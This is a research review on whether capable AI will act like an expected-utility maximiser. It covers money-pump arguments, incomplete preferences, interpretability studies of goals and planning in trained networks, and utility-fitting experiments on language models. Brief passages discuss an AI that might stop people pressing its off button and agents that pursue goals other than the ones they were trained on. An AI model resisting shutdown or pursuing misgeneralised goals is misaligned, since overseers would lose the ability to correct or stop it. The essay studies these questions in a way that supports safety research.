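This agent could lose its dollar in two trades. It starts with A+, an egg and a dollar, and accepts B in exchange because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It then trades B for A, the egg alone, because it doesn't prefer B to A.

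The dean's victim prefers to accept each offer, whereas the egg's owner could refuse either trade without going against any preference. Thornley therefore suggests a rule: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. The agent turned down the egg with the dollar when it accepted the album, and the egg alone is worse than the egg with the dollar, so the agent keeps the album.

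Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent take an option it likes less than one the rule forbids, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses to them. A rule that did this would be unattractive. Suppose the rule forbade one option for being worse than A+ and left the agent with only an option it liked even less. By transitivity, that option would also be worse than A+. The agent would have foreseen that giving up A+ could only lead to something worse, so it would have kept A+.

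Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that gaps like these are very common in ordinary life. They want to revise decision theory so that it can advise people with such gaps instead of calling them irrational.

### Should the past matter?

Gustafsson argues that preferential gaps are irrational. On this view, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. An agent holding the album can no longer get the egg with the dollar, so it makes no mistake if it takes the egg alone. But it has then given up a dollar for nothing, which is irrational, and Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series of choices must include an irrational choice. So the agent's mistake must have been accepting the album. From this conclusion Gustafsson builds a money pump in which an agent with gaps is rationally required to take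 every step.

Thornley rejects the assumption that only the future matters. An agent that follows Thornley's rule remembers what it has turned down and chooses accordingly. The egg's owner gives up nothing it prefers by doing this, so it isn't making the mistake of an investor who won't sell a share for less than it was once worth and may lose money by waiting. Even if Gustafsson is right about what is rational, an AI that follows the rule will keep its dollar.

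One of Thornley's commenters pointed out that the rule has a practical drawback, because the agent has to use some of its memory to keep track of what it has turned down. A robot that forgot everything overnight could accept the album on Monday and trade it for the egg alone on Tuesday.

### Gaining by a commitment

Even if nobody can force a loss on an agent with gaps in its preferences, it might do better without the gaps. John Wentworth once thought such an agent had nothing to fix, but Nate Soares changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that the agent can gain by committing itself to more complete preferences.

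They imagine that the two of them share a pizza and that either can veto a change of topping. Their utilities include these:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, because John would veto any change to anchovy and David would veto any change from it.

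Suppose the pair expects 120 dinners with one offer at each. At 40 of them, they will have mushroom and somebody will offer anchovy. At the other 80, they will have anchovy and somebody will offer pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they will eat 40 mushroom pizzas and 80 anchovy ones.

They could instead sign a contract. John gives up his veto on anchovy, and David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his veto on pepperoni. On average, 40 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 40 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They still expect to eat 80 anchovy pizzas, but they get 40 more pepperoni pizzas in place of the 40 mushroom ones, so John and David each gain 40 units of utility.

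A utility function now describes the pair's choices however the coin lands. If David gives up his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, we can treat pepperoni and anchovy as tied for first. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like these in their preferences have a reason to close them.

Thornley blames the original loss on short-sightedness, since John and David decide about each offer as if it were the last. If they planned for all the offers together, they could accept anchovy now for the sake of pepperoni later. An agent that never looks ahead would not notice what it was missing, so it would have no reason to sign a contract.

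Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for the pair to think about the future when signing the contract but not when trading. They suggest that the foresight might come from a designer, evolution or a training procedure. In that case, the argument no longer shows that a capable agent will complete its own preferences, but it may show that training will complete them.

That also depends on which offers the agent will get. Suppose that a short-sighted agent picks the egg with probability p and otherwise picks the album. There is a 50 per cent chance that anyone who picks the album can later exchange it for the egg with a dollar. Otherwise, anyone who picks the egg can later exchange it for the album with a dollar. The agent misses out if it picks the egg in the former case or the album in the latter, and the probability of this is

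0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

Committing to the egg or the album won't change that. If the odds were 60 to 40, committing to the album would reduce the chance of missing out to 40 per cent. An agent that could see the offers coming would never miss out, and it wouldn't need to prefer either one.

### Do the gaps survive?

Sami Petersen (not the Steve Petersen of the paperclip example) turned Thornley's idea into a general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Among the plans acceptable to it now, Petersen's agent follows one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that if such an agent knows what choices it might face, it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, as judged by its own preferences. The proof also covers choices with uncertain results. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no circle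 with a strict preference in it.

This refutes the claim that every agent without a utility function must choose a dominated strategy in some situation. But such an agent might come to behave as if it had complete preferences. Once it has given up the egg and dollar for the album, it will refuse the egg alone, as if it preferred the album.

Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. An agent that faces choices it had not foreseen may have to fill in some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proved that there is a limit to this. Suppose an agent can compare any two eggs and any two albums, but never an egg with an album. It may learn to pass over the worse eggs and albums, but however many choices it faces, its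 choice between the best egg and the best album will remain arbitrary.

Wentworth replied that safety depends on how the agent behaves after it has picked a plan. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build an AI that doesn't resist being shut down. Wentworth worries that such an AI would start by picking between a plan in which somebody presses the off button and a plan in which nobody does. If it picked the second plan, it might then stop people from pressing the button.

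Wentworth's point matters more to someone dealing with one particular machine, since a utility function may predict that machine's behavior very well once it has started. But before it starts, no utility function can predict which plan it will pick. If we ran a thousand copies, some might choose the egg and others the album, and adding a dollar to the egg might not change the proportions.

### What counts as going in a circle?

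All these arguments assume that we know what the agent has preferences about. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started, with less money. Grace jokingly describes this as the airline money-pumping its customer, but the customer wanted the trip.

Thornley considers an agent that pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares only about which flavour it has, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop, but if it cares about the series of exchanges, it may be getting what it wants.

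The axioms don't specify which description to use. They concern what an agent would choose between any two lotteries at a single moment, whereas we observe an agent making different choices at different times. We could treat each choice as revealing a preference about the state of the world at one instant, but then tourists who end up back where they started would count as irrational. If we let agents have preferences about whole histories, every series of choices is consistent, as in the example of the twitching robot.

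Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. The difference between having been to Paris and having stayed at home would count. But Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care whether you could once have had something for free, so the academic can't escape the pump by claiming to dislike contracts that were once available for free. This may be acceptable in a theory of how people ought to choose, but it doesn't help us predict an AI whose concerns we consider irrational. We have to know what the AI cares about before we can tell whether anyone is exploiting it.

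### How often does anyone meet a money pump?

Even an agent that is plainly inconsistent may never pay for it. Bales, who took apart the argument from exploitation in a separate paper, points out that some successful organisations have circular preferences. Imagine a company with three directors:

- Alice prefers Z to X and X to Y.
- Bob prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Carol prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

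A three-member board voting by majority can choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each by two votes to one. Many boards decide by majority vote, and competition hasn't driven their companies out of business. Presumably these cyclic preferences rarely cost the companies much money, or majority voting has advantages that make up for the losses.

To run a money pump, somebody has to know about the agent's inconsistent preferences, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. The dean can pump the academic because the dean controls all three contracts. Bales adds that people mostly exploit one another in other ways, such as fraud and threats. A utility function does not protect against these, since an AI whose preferences satisfied every axiom could still believe a swindler's lies and hand over its savings.

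Consistency also has drawbacks. An agent that describes the world in detail would need far too much computation to calculate expected utility exactly. Developers might do better to spend their effort teaching an AI about the stock market than removing its circular preferences.

An inconsistent AI might not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would sometimes pay to swap C for A, even though the present AI prefers C. This complicates Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving AI would remove its own inconsistencies, because removing them would mean giving up something the AI now wants.

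Not every violation of the axioms leads to a certain loss. Bales imagines an AI that considers the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad. It would pay the same fixed amount to avoid a 10 per cent chance of this, a 0.1 per cent chance, or any smaller chance. This violates the continuity axiom, but the AI gets the reduced risk it pays for. Gustafsson also accepts that violating continuity exposes an agent only to something close to a money pump.

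Bales concludes that AI will tend to move closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in situations it often encounters or where exploitation is a serious risk.

This fits Grace's view of coherence as a force that pushes AI towards pursuing goals. One reason to expect such a force is that an agent repairing its preferences starts from what it already wants. The academic who notices the dean's trick will probably settle on a favourite contract, and is unlikely to start wanting to change contracts for its own sake. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that this force acts only on agents with preferences that their own choices could frustrate, because a system without such preferences loses nothing by being inconsistent.

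### Measuring the force

How strong the force is depends on the circumstances. Imagine an AI that buys parts for a factory and has circular preferences about three suppliers. It places 10,000 orders a month. One order in a thousand sends it round the circle, at a cost of $20 in cancellation fees, so the circle costs the factory

10 × $20 = $200 a month

If checking each order for consistency cost 5 cents in computing, the checks would cost $500 a month, and the factory would do better to put up with the circle. But if a supplier discovered the circle and triggered it for profit a hundred times a day, the factory would lose about $60,000 a month and would quickly have the AI fixed.

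The theorems and money pumps don't show which of these cases is more typical. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much inconsistent agents lose in realistic markets, offices and computer networks, including ones where other AIs are looking for weaknesses. An AI can test offers much faster than a dean can, so inconsistencies that cause people almost no losses might start to cause large ones.

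Researchers would also need to know whether training reduces such losses. They could train similar networks in environments where exploitative offers are common, rare or absent, and then check the networks' preferences for cycles and gaps. The most informative test would use offers unlike any from training. A network that had only learned to refuse the dean's three contracts would still accept a new set, and we could not use a single utility function to predict its choices outside familiar situations. If training on some exploitative offers also protected the network against unfamiliar ones, that would be much better evidence that capable AI will come to resemble an expected-utility maximiser.

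## Whether trained networks represent goals and plan towards them

Tests with unfamiliar offers would tell us how a network behaves, but a network with one lasting goal and a network with many separate habits could pass the same tests. Researchers therefore also look for goals in the activity inside networks. To count as finding one, an experiment should meet three conditions:

- Some part of the network's activity encodes a target, such as the square where a piece of cheese lies.
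- If we alter that activity, the network acts as though the target had changed.
- The same activity does the same job in other tasks and contexts.

A thermostat's dial meets the first two conditions, because its position encodes a temperature and turning it changes when the heating comes on. The third condition doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has only one task. It matters for an AI that might be waiting for an opportunity to pursue its goal, because a target that exists only during one task cannot guide the AI between tasks.

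Researchers usually check the first condition with a probe, a simple program that they train to read some fact from a network's activity. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that fact. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict much of what comes next, but counting in twos takes no planning. To check the second condition, researchers have to intervene in the network. The most common method is activation patching, in which they copy some of the activity from one run of the network into another and see whether the output changes.

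### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

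An agent that ignores the coin will often reach it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent stayed competent because the training levels had many layouts, and it could do well only by learning to handle enemies and gaps wherever they appeared. But the coin was always at the end of the level. If the programmers had instead given the reward of 10 for reaching the end, the agent would have received the same rewards at the same moments, and every training step would have changed its weights in the same way. The reward therefore could not determine which of the two goals the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues think it learned to run right because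 that was easier.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

It is harder to say what the original agent was pursuing. It might have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. The training method uses an "actor", which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest just before the agent passed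 the wall, so someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected it to stop there.

This result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a network always learns to pursue its training objective, but it is weaker evidence that the network has some other goal. Langosco and colleagues inferred "move right" from behaviour and did not find any activity in the actor network that encodes a destination. A habit of going right whenever the way is clear would produce the same runs. They also say that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

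### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to finding an internal goal. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

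The network's choice was partly predictable from three distances. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes parted, a formula based on those distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps to it.

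About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, whose cells correspond to positions in the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers were where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. When they set just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to 5.5, the network often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze.

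These channels meet the first condition and partly meet the second. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find. The network fails the third condition even within its one task, because it follows the cheese in some mazes and not in others. This is largely what shard theory would predict, because the network contains both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", and the maze affects which one it follows.

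### Looking ahead in chess

A maze-runner can succeed with only a target and a sense of direction, but many goals require planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible continuations. They removed the search and studied the network alone, which processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move.

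In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, it should have some representation of the rook's later move. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position, and copied its activity for one square at a time into a run on the original position. The square of the third move, h4 in this puzzle, turned out to be unusually important. Patching it in the tenth of the network's 15 layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. If that move had a probability of 50 per cent, its odds were 1 to 1 and its log odds 0, so its new probability would be

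1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 13 per cent

For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55. An effect of that size would reduce a probability of 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting this connection to zero, which changes one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of an untrained network.

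Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only the 22,500 that this network could solve and a weaker one could not. So we know that the network looks ahead in some hard positions, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", and concludes that what the network has learned about typical good moves can override its look-ahead.

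These experiments show that the network represents future moves and uses them. But future moves are a means to winning, and none of the experiments identified a representation of winning that the network uses to compare plans. Since the network only plays chess, there is also no way to test whether it would pursue anything outside chess.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers had not given it a simulator of the game or a method for searching through plans.

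Bush and colleagues trained probes to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, these directions formed a map of arrows that usually joined boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate if the agent had to stand still for five steps before it began, as we would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

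Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent would normally solve by the short route. They intervened by adding the activity pattern for "the agent will never step here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. This made the agent solve the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer. The same intervention on a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded at most about a third of the time.

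Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design plans. Of its 96 channels, 59 store the future paths of the agent and the boxes. The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets, and extends them square by square until they meet. An obstacle produces negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes for the same box remain, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Wiping what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. When the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network could solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10.

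The values the network assigns to plans do not exactly match its training reward. The reward fell by 0.1 for each step, so a route of 20 steps should be worth 1 less than a route of 10, but the numbers in the path channels do not reflect this difference. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path joins up sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two routes.

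Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. The network certainly searches for plans, though nobody programmed it to. It is less clear whether it also has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the numbers used to rank the paths are part of the search itself. Its weights contain something like a lasting goal, since they connect boxes with targets in every puzzle. But this goal applies only to Sokoban boards, where the targets are always visible.

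### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models can do many tasks, so they are a better test of whether a goal carries over. A model writes one word at a time, so it could write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the last word and then looking for one that rhymes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses the rhyme first. The researchers trained a second, more interpretable model to imitate parts of the original. It breaks activity down into features, each of which tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a topic.

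Given the first line of a poem about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it, Claude compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable earlier in that line, since it leads naturally to a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because their tools missed some of the features.

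Later work suggests that planning of this kind depends on the model. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. They gave models in the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently wrote "an". Smaller models often wrote "a", but making the "accountant" features five times as strong corrected many of these mistakes. When writing couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom prepared for it much before the end of the line.

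Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because these models still relied on the last word of the first line. Someone who had used only probes would have concluded that all three models had planned the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (2026) had similarly found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on that last word.

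The "rabbit" features in Claude meet the first two conditions about as well as anything in a language model does. But in the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme came only about eight tokens after the line break, and a model no longer needs the target once it has written the word. So a model can plan skilfully towards a word without having a goal that lasts beyond the line.

### A language model in a maze

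Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in their study of GPT-OSS-20B, the model that was drawn to useless keys. The model received each grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one step at a time. The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side, with six wall densities, from no walls to a full maze. The model attempted ten grids of each size and density, ten times each. All its moves were optimal when there were no walls, but only two-thirds were optimal in full mazes.

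When there was no door to open, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves were towards the useless key. This is less striking than it looks, because fewer than 3 per cent of its moves were wrong and random mistakes would be towards the key about half the time. Almost every step takes the model either nearer to the key or farther away.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the model is attracted to keys. It could choose between two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, and it picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in identical grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions do not always suppress this association. The CoinRun researchers had seen a more extreme case.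 They rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When they tested it in mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

Arghal and colleagues then used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. A small neural network correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares, using the model's activity before the model began to reason. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but its reconstruction of the walls was imprecise. A simpler, linear probe did much worse, identifying 39 per cent of the squares on 11-by-11 grids.

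The reconstructed map may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map. We would expect this from a model that pursues the goal with an imprecise representation of where things are. However, two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so a wrong move could easily be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

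The probes also recovered plans, though faint ones. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict its next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before. For longer sequences, the activity from before the reasoning was more informative. From it, the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would succeed in

0.25^5 = 0.1 per cent

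of cases. So the activity does contain information about later moves, but far too little to read off a whole route. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next step.

They had little success changing the model's moves by patching in activity from grids where the model or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing all the activity for the text of the grid is much like showing the model another grid. The map therefore meets the first condition, but we do not know whether the model uses the particular activity that the probes read to choose its moves.

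The behavioural results are still good evidence that a few lines of text in a prompt can give a language model a goal that organises many separate decisions. Wherever the goal square was, the model headed for it, and it fetched a key on the way if it needed one. But each run ended when the model reached the square or ran out of steps, so the experiments don't show whether the model has any goal of its own that persists from one conversation to the next.

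The attraction to keys is more likely to reflect something lasting, since it did not come from the instructions. Researchers could look for the activity behind it in these grids, then check for the same activity when the model works on a written adventure story or a program that manages passwords. If strengthening that activity made the model seek out keys in all of these settings, the attraction would meet the third condition, though only for a modest goal. If this worked only in grids, the attraction would be better described as a habit than a goal.

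### How much researchers can explain

Nobody can yet list everything a trained network represents and check whether the list includes a lasting goal. The Sokoban network is tiny by current standards, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account of it as the most detailed of any network of its complexity. Even so, they could not work out what 21 of its 96 channels do.

The gaps are much larger in language models. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The 2026 studies of rhymes and articles make more precise claims about more models, but they concern how a model arrives at a single word. A goal that influenced a model's decisions over weeks of work might be spread across many layers, and might be active only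 in situations that nobody has thought to test. Failing to find such a goal with today's methods would be only weak evidence that the model didn't have one.

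## Whether one utility function describes what language models choose and do

Researchers can check whether a language model's choices are as consistent as they would be if it had a lasting goal, even when nobody can find such a goal inside it. If a single utility function described the model, a function fitted to some of its choices would predict the others, whether the model was answering a questionnaire, diagnosing a patient or working on software for a week.

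### Thousands of forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the models would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because the order of the options can affect the answer.

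A model might choose the parrot in seven cases out of ten, which an ordinary utility function cannot represent. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and property rights for AIs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The probability of choosing the parrot is

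Φ( (1.1 − 0.5) / √(0.64 + 0.36) ) = Φ(0.6) = 73 per cent

If the parrot's mean were 2.5, the probability would be 98 per cent. So the formula predicts that a model will waver between outcomes of similar value but choose consistently when one is much better.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices, then used them to predict choices they had kept out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. These models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all trios of outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of trios were circular.

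Larger models also gave firmer answers, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming complete. This is weaker evidence, because someone who cannot compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album will still write "A" or "B" if those are the only answers allowed, and might write the same letter every time.

Mazeika and colleagues next tested how models value uncertain outcomes. They compared the utility of a lottery, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing, with the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. The two were closer in more capable models. This was also true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of the various Democratic candidates winning, weighted by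 their chances. In another test, one situation led to a good result with a probability of 70 per cent and another with a probability of 20 per cent. More capable models tended to value such situations according to their likely results, but not when the experimenters made the probabilities unrealistic.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities guide other answers by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. This is a real connection, but it leaves many answers unexplained, and the test covered only the models' answers, not their actions.

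The fitted function can reveal preferences that contradict a model's answers to direct questions. Mazeika and colleagues modeled the utility of N lives in a country as a·ln(N) + b, then used the fitted curves to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. If a is 1 for two countries but b is 2.3 lower for one of them, ten lives there have the same utility as one life in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life.

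One result from Mazeika and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a goal that stays the same over time. They offered models $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later, and GPT-4o's answers closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, on which the value of money falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, if a sum n months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value, an agent choosing between $1,000 now and $1,400 in five months takes the $1,000, because the later sum is worth only $933 to it. If both payments were 20 months further off, they would be worth $333 and $400, and the agent would choose to wait for the larger one. Twenty months later, it would change its mind only because time had passed. The curve implies such a reversal, but Mazeika and colleagues did not observe one, because GPT-4o made all its choices from the standpoint of "now".

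### Improving one option by degrees

It is fairly easy to find a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices, but harder to find one that still fits when the options change. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Thornley's test for preferential gaps, with the egg and the extra dollar, works similarly.

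Ajayi and colleagues took statements from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about a recession, for instance, might run from a very deep one to a very mild one. After people and another language model had checked the ladders, the researchers kept 100. They then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gave a curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next.

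The percentages of curves that passed were as follows for models tested both with and without reasoning before they answered:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Reasoning greatly helped all the GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Size did not have the effect Mazeika and colleagues had reported, since the Mini version of GPT-5.4 beat the full version with and without reasoning.

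When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99 per cent of the time, so the models' failures did not come from misunderstanding the ladders. A model might therefore have circular preferences, preferring the fifth step to the fourth, the fourth to an unrelated statement, and the unrelated statement to the fifth.

Such circles can be common even though Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1 per cent of trios. The likely explanation is that they picked their trios at random, and three random states of the world usually differ a lot in value. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly, so a small effect of wording can reverse a choice. A utility function may therefore describe a model's large preferences well but its small ones poorly. This seriously limits its use for predicting an agent's plans, because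 the best few plans the agent is considering are often close in value.

However, the percentages rank the models less neatly than the table suggests. A curve that climbs from 10 to 90 per cent fails if it dips from 50 to 48 on the way, while a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score partly because its average curves were notably flat. Even with reasoning, its choices reliably followed the steps in only 58 per cent of cases. A version of GLM-4.5 without any assistant training followed the steps in 87 per cent of cases, but only 10 per cent of its curves had no dips. If Opus ranks the survival of a species above any improvement in the economy, it will give the same answer at all seven steps. This is consistent, but the experimenters can't learn from it how Opus weighs a mild recession against a severe one.

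Results also varied by subject. With reasoning, the models' curves passed 89 per cent of the time on ladders about life and species but only 39 per cent on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the texts they learned from. If they are right, further training on similar texts may not produce a single utility function.

### Working for a preferred outcome

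Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models put more effort into getting what they want, as people usually do. They first repeated the fitting procedure of Mazeika and colleagues with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved among various religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted functions predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and the utility of saving members of any one group rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

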